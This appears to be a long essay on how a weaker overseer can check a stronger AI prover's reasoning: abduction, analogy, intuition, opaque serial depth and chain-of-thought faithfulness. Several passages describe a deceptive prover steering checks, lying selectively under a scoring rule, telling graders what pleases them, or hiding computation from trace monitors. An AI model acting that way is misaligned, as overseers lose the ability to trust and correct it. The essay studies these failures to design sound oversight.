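Dellsén applies the formula to scientific communities and argues that the probability depends on facts such as how scientists organise their work and how long they have accepted a theory. For an overseer who relies on a prover, *f* must be the chance that the prover would *report* a rival. If the prover would never report one, *f* is zero and the probability stays at 20%, however thoroughly the prover has searched. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2013) also examines when a failed search for rivals supports a theory. In a later post, Dawid and colleagues warn that the support may be negligible and that its strength depends heavily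 on the subject.

The overseer can learn more from a search by rewarding a second AI for finding rival explanations, as in debate. If the second AI would find and report a serious rival 90% of the time when one exists, and it reports none, the 20% rises to 71%. If a third AI that is equally good and makes independent mistakes also reports none, the figure rises to 96%. But if the third AI has the same training as the second and overlooks the same causes, the figure stays at 71%.

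An AI rewarded for every alternative explanation that fits the evidence can always produce another. It could say that vandals faked the cracks, then that they did so on a different night. The philosopher Andre Kukla gave general recipes for producing such alternatives to any scientific theory. One is to suppose that powerful beings are manipulating our experience to make the theory look true. Kyle Stanford dismisses Kukla's alternatives as ordinary scepticism, since they would count equally against any belief.

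The overseer must therefore judge how plausible each rival explanation is, and may get this wrong. Suppose the lorry and rust are the only serious causes, so the lorry's probability should be 80%. If the engineer mistakenly gives the vandals a score of 0.015, the lorry's probability falls to 40%. A competitor rewarded for suggesting other explanations makes it harder for a false explanation to pass, but can also lead the overseer to reject a true one. Rewarding the competitor only for explanations that the engineer later confirms would discourage far-fetched suggestions.

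A track-record check can estimate how often the prover's list includes the true explanation. The engineer could give the model 200 old cases in which later repairs revealed the cause. If the model lists the true cause in 150 of them, and the new case is similar, there is about a 75% chance that the new list includes the true cause. If the comparison with rust gives the lorry an 80% probability, assuming the true cause is listed, the lorry's overall probability is about 60%. This estimate is reliable only if the model lists causes as candidly in live cases as in old ones.

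### Predictions that separate explanations

New evidence can sometimes settle which explanation is right without a complete list of the possible explanations. In the 19th century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier separately proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846, within about one degree of where Leverrier had predicted. Leverrier later proposed another unseen planet, close to the Sun, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but decades of searching never confirmed it. The true explanation was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody had thought of until 1915.

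An observation helps to choose between explanations only if it is more likely under some than under others. The overloaded lorry and the missing soil might both lead the engineer to expect cracks on the underside of the deck, so finding them would not favour either. A survey of the support would be more useful. Suppose there is a 98% chance that the support is still level if the cause is the lorry or rust, but only a 10% chance if the river has washed away the soil. With all three causes on the list, finding the support level raises the lorry's probability from 30% to 68%, while finding that the support has sunk lowers it to about 1%.

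The survey could also show that the list of causes is incomplete. If the engineer had considered only the lorry and rust, finding that the support had sunk would leave the probability that the lorry was the cause at 80%, because the result is equally unlikely under both causes. But it had only a 2% chance under either one, which is a good reason to suspect that the true cause is missing. This check works only if the engineer chooses a measurement that the missing cause affects, and a dishonest prover that knew the cause could recommend other tests.

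## Analogy, or inference from similar cases

An analogical argument can leave out a crucial difference between two cases, much as an abduction can leave out a rival explanation. Suppose a model produces the argument that a county's bridge will carry 40-tonne lorries because another bridge, which the same contractor built from the same drawings, already does. The premises may all be true, but if the other bridge stands on rock and the county's bridge stands on loose gravel, the county's bridge could still collapse under a 40-tonne lorry.

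Philosophers call the familiar case (here the sister bridge) the source and the new one the target.

### Which similarities count

John Stuart Mill proposed in 1843 that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, any further property of one has a 90% chance of belonging to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody can say how to count properties. Having the same drawings could count as one similarity between the bridges or as 400 matching dimensions. The listed properties also aren't a random sample, because someone arguing for the conclusion will look for similarities and a critic will look for differences.

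Some similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so. Nobody has found a general rule that separates good analogies from bad ones.

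In 1966 Mary Hesse distinguished similarities between two cases from causal relations within each. If two bridges are made of the same steel, the shared material is a similarity, and the steel's role in holding each bridge up is a causal relation. To accept an analogy, Hesse required observable similarities, a causal connection in the known case between the shared features and the inferred one, and no known essential difference between the cases. For example, physicists modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. In Hesse's view, this analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

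Her conditions exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path. He inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal connection between those properties and attraction to points.

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) looked only at the form of the relations and favoured analogies that match a whole system of connected relations over those that match isolated features. Water in a pipe is a good model for current in a wire because pressure, flow and resistance are related just as voltage, current and electrical resistance are. But a closer match can make an argument weaker. Take the argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than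 the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

In Paul Bartha's 2010 account, the arguer must state how the shared features are connected to the further one in the source, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target. Suppose we know that a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and conjecture that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The proof for rectangles uses the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. This also holds for three numbers. For a box with edges *a*, *b* and *c*, the surface area fixes the sum *ab* + *bc* + *ca*, and the product of those three terms is the square of the volume. The volume is therefore largest when the three terms are equal,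 which happens only when the box is a cube, so in this case the connection proves the conjecture.

### What an overseer can check

Bartha's account divides the engineer's work into four questions:

1. Do the two bridges really share the features the model lists? The engineer can compare the drawings and test the steel.
2. Does the stated link hold in the source? The engineer can calculate whether a bridge of that design, on rock, should carry 40 tonnes.
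3. Are the shared features the ones that matter?
4. Is there an important difference that the model has not mentioned?

The first two are narrow questions about things the engineer can inspect directly. The third is easier if the model has stated the link, because the engineer can see that the calculation uses the strength of the steel but not the contractor's name. The fourth needs an omission check.

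The prover also chooses which similar case to cite. Suppose 30 bridges resemble the county's equally well, and 27 of them failed a load test at 40 tonnes. The model can cite one of the three that passed, and the engineer may find nothing wrong with the comparison. Asking for every similar bridge would reveal the 27 failures, but it would also turn the analogy into an induction from 30 cases with a 10% pass rate.

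Todd Davies and Stuart Russell showed how adding a premise can turn an analogy into a deduction. Suppose a used car's year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history completely determine its value to a particular buyer. If two cars match on all six, and one is worth £4,000 to that buyer, so is the other. The overseer then only has to check whether the list is complete and the cars match. But people often rely on analogies because they have no such list. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one purpose of testing drugs on animals is to discover reactions that no theory predicts.

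### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, its sellers advertised it as completely safe and distributed it in 46 countries. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that it had caused malformations in at least 10,000 children worldwide by the time it left the market in 1961. *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* states that screening in animals had suggested the drug was safe. Nobody had observed birth defects in mice or rats, according to *New insight into teratogenic effects of (S)-thalidomide in zebrafish embryos*.

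Someone reasoning by analogy from mice might argue that thalidomide will not deform the limbs of unborn children, because it does not deform those of unborn mice, and mice and people are both mammals whose young develop in the womb.

The similarity is real. To check the claim about mice, an overseer would have to ask whether anyone had given the drug to pregnant mice and examined their young, since a lack of observed defects means little if nobody looked. Later experiments support the claim. Mice did not develop the characteristic defects even at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, 8,000 times the 0.5 milligrams per kilogram to which people are sensitive, according to *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*.

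The argument fails at the link because it gives no reason why the mice were unharmed. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* describes a likely reason, which two research groups found in 2018. In human cells, thalidomide causes a protein called CRBN to mark another protein, SALL4, for destruction. Inherited faults in the SALL4 gene cause malformations similar to those caused by thalidomide. The drug does not have this effect on mouse SALL4. The mice were therefore protected by a feature that people lack, and the many features the two species share were irrelevant.

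An overseer who knew only part of this could still have gone wrong. *Unlocking a dark past* reports that human and mouse CRBN differ at one critical position, but that mice engineered to have the human version there still had no limb defects, because mouse SALL4 differs too. Correcting only for the CRBN difference would have made the mice look like a better model, but the conclusion would have been just as false. The known differences also don't explain the results in every species. *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* notes that zebrafish and chickens have the protective form of CRBN at that position, but researchers have reported limb or fin defects in both.

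Drawing analogies from several species could have misled people about thalidomide, although textbooks often advise that several analogies with the same conclusion make it stronger. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* quotes a review that describes tests done after the disaster. Researchers tried about 10 strains of rats, 15 of mice and 11 breeds of rabbits, among other animals, and produced birth defects only occasionally. A long list of unharmed species would have looked like strong evidence that the drug was safe.

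A critic could have answered the argument without knowing about either protein. Thalidomide causes birth defects in some rabbits, so being a mammal does not protect unborn young from the drug. The critic would only have needed a reason to keep testing species until one was harmed.

### Legal precedent

Courts give such critics a formal role. Under the doctrine of precedent, judges must decide a case the same way as relevantly similar earlier cases, so lawyers argue over which similarities and differences matter. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. It reasoned that a manufacturer must take reasonable care when carelessness could foreseeably harm a customer who has no chance to examine the product first. In 1941 a court extended this principle to engineers whose negligent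 repair caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

A judge may know much less about cranes than the people in the case, but does not have to find this distinction alone, because the defendant's lawyers have every reason to look for it. The judge then only has to decide whether it matters, and can use the reasons given in the earlier judgment to do so. Those reasons make a chance to inspect the product relevant, but not the difference between a bottle and a crane. Both sides can also read the published judgments, so neither can easily hide an inconvenient case. An overseer who wanted the same protection would have to give the critic access to the prover's sources.

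Legal precedent shows that opponents can turn an open-ended search for omissions into narrower questions, but not how often judges answer them correctly, because courts often have no independent answer to compare with. An appeal can reveal that other judges disagree, but those judges may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends precedent on the practical grounds that it makes decisions predictable and lets the law change gradually. Those are good reasons to follow precedent even if some analogies are wrong, but they give little support to using analogy in engineering, where a wrong conclusion can make a bridge collapse.

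Lawyers also have an easier search than scientists in one respect, because the principle that links a precedent to a new case is written down. In 1957 no critic, however skilled, could have pointed to the difference in SALL4.

### Evidence on language models

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) found that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of the analogy problems they tested. One type of problem used strings of letters. For example, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k m*.

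Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the problems to look less like anything in the training data. They shuffled the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest letter problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, and GPT-4 averaged 45%. In number puzzles laid out as a grid, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48% when the blank was moved from its usual corner, while people's scores rose slightly.

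In another test, GPT-4 and people chose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 problems when the right story came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. A prover could easily exploit an overseer with GPT-4's bias by putting its preferred comparison first.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that GPT-4 struggled with shuffled alphabets because it counts poorly. It did about as well as people when it could write and run code to find each letter's position. Lewis and Mitchell objected that the problems require only an understanding of "next" and "previous", not counting.

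Newer models have largely made this dispute outdated. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 problems each in a shuffled alphabet. Half the problems used neighbouring letters and half used letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99% | 97% |
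| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

People in an earlier study scored 51.5% on the harder half. The test covers only one shuffled alphabet. Its design had been public for about two years, so some models may have trained on similar problems.

Analogies between very different things remained harder for the models tested in *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026). Its 200 puzzles turn everyday objects and processes into patterns of coloured squares. In one, "ice" squares melt when they touch "hot water" squares, and the total number of squares stays the same. Undergraduates got the answer exactly right 58% of the time in one attempt, while the best model, GPT 5.2, solved 48% of the puzzles in up to 12 attempts. The result is weak evidence about the best current models, because all four models tested date from late 2025 and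 one researcher graded every answer.

For oversight, the difference between strong and weak models matters more than the best score. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), McGovern, Craig and colleagues had models compare a story with 20 others, some of which illustrated the same proverb. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored a matching story above a non-matching one about 89% of the time. Two small Llama models did so 49% and 45% of the time, no better than chance. A weak overseer may therefore be unable to recognize on its own that two cases have the same structure.

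A weaker overseer might still be able to check an analogy that a stronger model spells out. None of these experiments tested that, because they asked models to solve or rank analogies, not to judge another system's argument. A direct test could use drugs whose effects in people are already known. The stronger model would choose which animal results to cite and which differences between animals and people to mention, and the overseer would accept or reject its conclusion, with and without a critic's help.

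### Analogy as a source of hypotheses

Many scientists use an analogy only to decide what to test. Franklin ended his comparison with "Let the experiment be made." In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, a reaction he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did. On this view, a good analogy shows that an idea is worth testing but doesn't make it probable enough to act on.

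Probability theory gives some support to this view. In the standard account, people should change their confidence in a hypothesis only when they get new evidence, but an analogy often just rearranges facts they already know. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies instead help set a hypothesis's starting probability, before any test.

An example from mathematics shows why the test is still needed. Any polygon can be cut into finitely many pieces that form any other polygon of the same area. The analogous claim about flat-sided solids of equal volume is false. Max Dehn proved in 1900 that a regular tetrahedron cannot be cut into finitely many flat-sided pieces that form a cube of the same volume.

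Analogy is much safer for an overseer when it only suggests what to test. If the engineer uses the sister bridge only to choose which load test to run, a bad analogy wastes a test, but if she relies on it to open the road, a bad analogy could kill people. Even when used only to guide research, a bad analogy can waste a lot of effort. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms give off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and spent years looking for musical patterns in the light. Quantum mechanics later gave an entirely different explanation.

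Sometimes the conclusion of an analogy can't be tested directly. Archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots from Peru. Potters there today use such marks to identify their own work when they share a kiln, but nobody can ask the Moche whether they did the same. Physicists have a similar problem with Hawking radiation, which black holes should emit according to theory. Radin Dardashti and colleagues argue that experiments on laboratory systems with matching equations can help confirm it. Karen Crowther and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether those equations describe real black holes.

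## Intuition, or judgement without stated steps

An overseer can examine the familiar case cited in an argument by analogy, but an intuitive judgement, such as the bridge inspector's unexplained verdict that the deck will hold, comes with no steps to check.

Other judgements can also come without stated steps. An engineer who says "fine for 40 tonnes" may be applying a rule of thumb or may have done a calculation without writing it down. If an overseer asks for reasons, the engineer will give a heuristic or a deduction to check, but the inspector can only add that the bridge looked right.

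If anyone can test the answer, the missing steps don't matter. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) mentions a puzzle in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone can see that it is right. Intuition is a problem for an overseer when testing the conclusion is dangerous, slow or impossible, as it is with the bridge.

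### Unfolding an intuition into steps

The extended Church–Turing argument for debate seems to cover intuition too. If an expert's judgement is a computation, it should break down into simple steps, and a person with enough time could check them all.

Psychology gives some support to the idea that intuition is a computation. Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a cue in the situation calls up information from the expert's memory. By one estimate, chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

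Researchers have sometimes put an intuition into words. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't say how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter questioned them about particular cases and drew up a list of signs. Some of the signs were new to medicine, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training course.

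In Goldberg's study, 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. Each formula had eleven weights, and an overseer could read it in a minute. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they modelled, because they applied the same weights every time.

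But "simple step" has two meanings in this argument. In a neural network, the simple steps are multiplications and additions. Someone who checked them all would know that the network outputs "the bridge will hold", but not whether that is true. The steps support the conclusion only if each one is a reason that a person can judge, such as "cracks this narrow mean that the steel is sound".

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* acknowledges that a justification made of such reasons may be too long for anyone to produce. Training may have condensed a whole data set into quick heuristics, and the full case for one of them could then be about as long as the data set. If that is a trillion words, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years. Recursive debate is meant to avoid this by expanding only the disputed part, but it fails when neither debater can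 locate the error. A commenter on the post suggested that false claims about what a model has learned might soon contradict each other, which would give a critic something to point to. Nobody has worked out how much this helps.

The expert's concepts may also have no short equivalent in human terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy falls to 50–65%. This suggests that the network chooses its moves using something other than the concepts chess players have names for, although the deeper layers could also encode those concepts in a form that is harder to read.

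### Hidden steps in a neural network

When a language model writes out its reasoning, an overseer can read some of the steps. The closest thing the model has to an intuition is the computation between one written word and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how long a chain of steps that computation can contain.

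A network can be treated as a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers, such as adding or multiplying. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the network's depth is that of the shallowest one, excluding circuits large enough to store every answer in a table. *Opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth between consecutive points that people can interpret, such as words of the model's written reasoning.

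Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with 0, which takes two steps.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step, since the multiplications can happen together), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (two steps), and replaces a negative result with 0 (one step). That makes four.
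- The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes three steps.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network carries out 47 operations in all.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that Google's Gemma 3 models have depths of at most 4,490 with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 with 4 billion, 8,754 with 12 billion and 11,662 with 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high. The figures are upper bounds because finding the shallowest possible circuit is probably infeasible. A model may also use much less depth than it has.

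The bounds limit how many steps can follow one another, but not how many can happen at once. Adding a million numbers in pairs takes only 20 rounds, and a shallow network could compare a photograph of a bridge with a vast number of learned patterns at the same time. A low depth is therefore some evidence against long hidden planning, but little evidence about how good a model's intuitive judgements can be. It also doesn't make those judgements easier to break into steps that a person can check. The largest Gemma 3 model does roughly 27 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word, and someone checking one multiplication a second would need more than 850 years.

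In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, doubling the length of the text adds only a few steps per layer, but other designs allow much longer hidden chains. A recurrent network passes hidden values from each word to the next, so its chain grows in proportion to the length of the text. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing words. If nobody can interpret those states, 1,000 rounds of this in the largest Gemma 3 model would raise the bound on hidden steps from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. A model with a lasting memory that people can't read has no fixed limit.

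All these figures depend on what counts as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter standard. Written words count if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material people can understand, if developers have not added symbols without human meanings, and if they have not modified the model to treat the words as a code for something else. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, internal width *d* and a text of *S* tokens (words or parts of words), the depth is then roughly

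*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. A developer can work this out before training begins. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

Their standard still counts words as interpretable if ordinary training later turns them into gibberish, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that an overseer can follow what the model writes. They chose this standard because nobody can know before training how readable the text will stay. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the company's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be one cause, though OpenAI's chief scientist has said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

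### What a model can do without its written steps

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that some tasks are beyond any transformer that can't write down intermediate results, however it was trained. The paper defines a task's *ceiling* as the best accuracy a circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. A model whose written reasoning is replaced with filler can't exceed that ceiling.

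In one of their tests, a model gets an object's starting orientation and a list of rotations, and has to work out which of 60 orientations the object ends up in. The order of the rotations matters, and for long lists the ceiling is no better than guessing. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. With filler in place of those steps, they were right 1.5–1.9% of the time, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models that had never written steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

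Ordinary mathematics problems vary more. On the benchmark MATH-500, four open models' accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points with filler, to 13–33%. One of them lost 82 points on a harder competition set. The largest of these models has only 32 billion parameters, so leading models may well solve many more problems without writing out any steps.

He and colleagues also conclude that if a prover gives only its answer, a shallow checker that could verify the answer could also have found it. This is clearly true of the rotation task, because the checker could test all 60 orientations at once and pick the one that passes. It isn't true of factoring an RSA number, because multiplying two large numbers is a shallow computation but there are far too many pairs of candidates to test. The argument applies best to questions with few possible answers. Whether a bridge will hold has only two, so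 an overseer who could reliably check the inspector's verdict without any stated reasoning could also reach that verdict without the inspector.

### When experience makes an intuition trustworthy

An overseer who can't check a judgement can still check its source's track record. Kahneman, who had spent a career studying errors of judgement, and Klein, who had studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders, agreed that intuitive skill develops under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

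Burning buildings usually show signs before they collapse, and a fire commander soon finds out whether a warning was right. Individual share prices show no such signs, because if public information could predict a rise, the price would already have risen. Philip Tetlock found that experienced political experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician often had a hunch that particular patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and confirmed his predictions. A bridge inspector faces a milder version of this problem. Repair crews who open up a deck soon show whether the inspector was right about rust, but an inspector who closes every bridge that looks weak never finds out which would have held.

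An expert's track record is better evidence of skill than their confidence. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Skill in one task also doesn't guarantee skill in a similar one. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors who are good at checking accounts may be poor at spotting fraud. An overseer should therefore test an expert on the type of judgement at issue.

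Both conditions should apply to models as well, though a model can meet them more easily because training with automatic marking gives immediate feedback on far more cases than any person could see. Statistical methods can also use cues too weak for people to notice or apply consistently. A review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. A model may therefore have good intuitions about a task that human experts do badly, but only a test can show whether it does.

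### Scoring stated probabilities

A track record is more informative when the source gives probabilities instead of plain verdicts. Suppose an inspector states the chance that each of 200 bridges will need major repair within a year. The inspector is *calibrated* if about 80% of the bridges rated at 80% need it, and the same holds for every other probability.

Calibration alone isn't very useful. If 40 of the 200 bridges need repair, an inspector who says 20% for every bridge is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which to repair. Another inspector says 60% for 40 of the bridges, of which 24 need repair, and 10% for the other 160, of which 16 do. This inspector is equally well calibrated and much more useful.

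The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bridge needs repair and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The inspector who always says 20% scores 0.16, and the one who separates the bridges into two groups scores 0.12.

The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that people get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but says *q* expects a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If the errors weren't squared, people could lower their expected error by exaggerating. Someone who believes 70% would expect an average error of 0.42 by saying 70%, but only 0.30 by saying 100%.

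A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the source has nothing to gain beyond its score. A prover that wants the overseer to accept one false verdict could answer 999 questions honestly and lie about the next, which would worsen its average Brier score by at most 0.001. The overseer also needs enough cases for the score to be informative, as it does when testing a rule learned from data.

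### Questions with no answer key

Nobody can compile a record for some questions, because nobody ever learns the answers. Christiano calls such facts *inaccessible information*. For example, an overseer can score a model's predictions of what Alice will say next, but cannot score its answers about what she is thinking, even though the model may need a detailed representation of her thoughts to predict well. Similarly, anyone can see whether a machine breaks tomorrow, but perhaps not whether one of its parts has hidden damage today.

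Christiano calls a fact accessible if the overseer can check it, or if the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly would also output it. Long-range forecasts may qualify in the second way. A model trained to predict events a day ahead might also predict events a year ahead correctly, though Christiano isn't sure it would.

A model's good record on questions an overseer can check may be no evidence about its answers to other questions. Suppose two models represent the world equally well, but one reports what its representation implies and the other gives whatever answer will most satisfy the person grading it. On questions with an answer key, the most satisfying answer is usually the true one, so the two models have the same record. Their answers differ only on questions without a key, such as whether someone is really happy. Requiring consistent answers may not distinguish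 the models, because a capable model could make its pleasing answers consistent.

Christiano suggests that working out what the overseer wants to hear may take more computation than reporting the truth, so training that rewards using less computation might favour the honest model. But it isn't clear how to use this without making the model somewhat less capable.

### Teaching the overseer

An overseer could try to learn the expert's intuition instead of asking for a simpler argument. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

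Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that might represent concepts. They kept a concept only if another AI could learn it from examples and if it contained information not found in human games. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four leading grandmasters, without explaining the concepts in words. The players first solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

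All four players' scores rose, from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. Each player saw only 12 to 16 puzzles in each of the three phases, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. No comparison group practised without seeing the solutions, so practice or easier puzzles may explain part of the gain.

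An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. The grandmasters therefore got better at predicting the program's choices, but not necessarily at catching its mistakes. An overseer who learned from a dishonest prover in this way could pick up its errors along with its skill. Chess players can guard against this by trying a new idea in games and seeing whether they win, but an overseer learning to judge Alice's thoughts would have no such test.

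The four pupils were also among the best players in the world, and the study did not test whether club players could learn the same concepts. Kahneman and Klein point out that other grandmasters could see the merit of Bobby Fischer's or Garry Kasparov's ideas when someone led them through the moves, even though they couldn't have found those ideas themselves. That would be enough for an overseer, who only has to judge a conclusion. But because Schut and colleagues discarded every concept that another AI couldn't learn, their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's skill could be taught to anyone.

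## Written reasoning traces and what they let an overseer check

Most leading language models write a long *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer who can read it seems to have the steps behind a verdict, which the bridge inspector could not give. Suppose a model concludes that the county's bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry, and its trace covers the span, the weight of the deck and the resulting bending. The county engineer could use this trace in two ways.

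One way to use a written reasoning trace is to read it as an argument for the conclusion. The overseer then needs to check only whether the premises are true and the steps follow, not how the model arrived at its answer.

An overseer can also read the trace as a record of how the model decided. The engineer might want to know whether the model was swayed by a note in the file about how much the mayor wants the road open. Whether the trace can show this depends on its *faithfulness*, the degree to which it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can be faithful without its reasoning being valid, or the reverse.

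### Right answers with invalid traces

Checking traces as arguments is usually slow, because they are in ordinary language. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, got round this with iGSM, a program that generates school-style arithmetic problems and keeps a list of which quantities each answer depends on. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. Totals wrap round at 23, so 39 becomes 16. A valid trace runs as follows:

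1. Ilea per manatee: *w* = 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: *A* = 3 + *w* = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: *Q* = *A* = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: *m* = *Q* + *w* = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per marsh: *A* × *m* = 336, which becomes 14.

A program checks that the trace defines each quantity before using it, that each step uses the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last line gives the quantity in the question. If step 4 used *A* + *w*, it would still give 16, because *A* and *Q* are both 21. The program would still reject that step, since *A* is a count of manatees, not organs.

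Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, always with valid traces. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including levels harder than any in its training.

| Operations needed | Answers that were right | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

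At 23 operations, 750 right answers came with invalid traces. Of these traces, 384 showed no error when read on their own, since the equations were well formed and the arithmetic was correct. Almost all of the 384 used the wrong quantity somewhere, which a reader could discover only by comparing the trace with the problem.

Some of the right answers were probably luck, since there are only 23 possible answers and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. With a wider range of answers, fewer faulty derivations would end at the right one. Even so, the result shows that track-record checks can mislead. An overseer who tested this model on 15-operation problems would find that right answers and valid traces nearly always went together, and would be wrong to expect the same on harder problems.

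Text can also help a model without being an argument that anyone could check. In another version of the experiment, the training traces had roughly the first 30% of their sentences scrambled into nonsense. The model learned to write nonsense followed by normal sentences, so none of its traces passed the check. It still answered 75% of the 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer with no trace. Training on traces from unrelated problems gave no benefit. On problems with up to 15 operations, a model trained that way answered 82% correctly, compared with 88% for the one with no trace.

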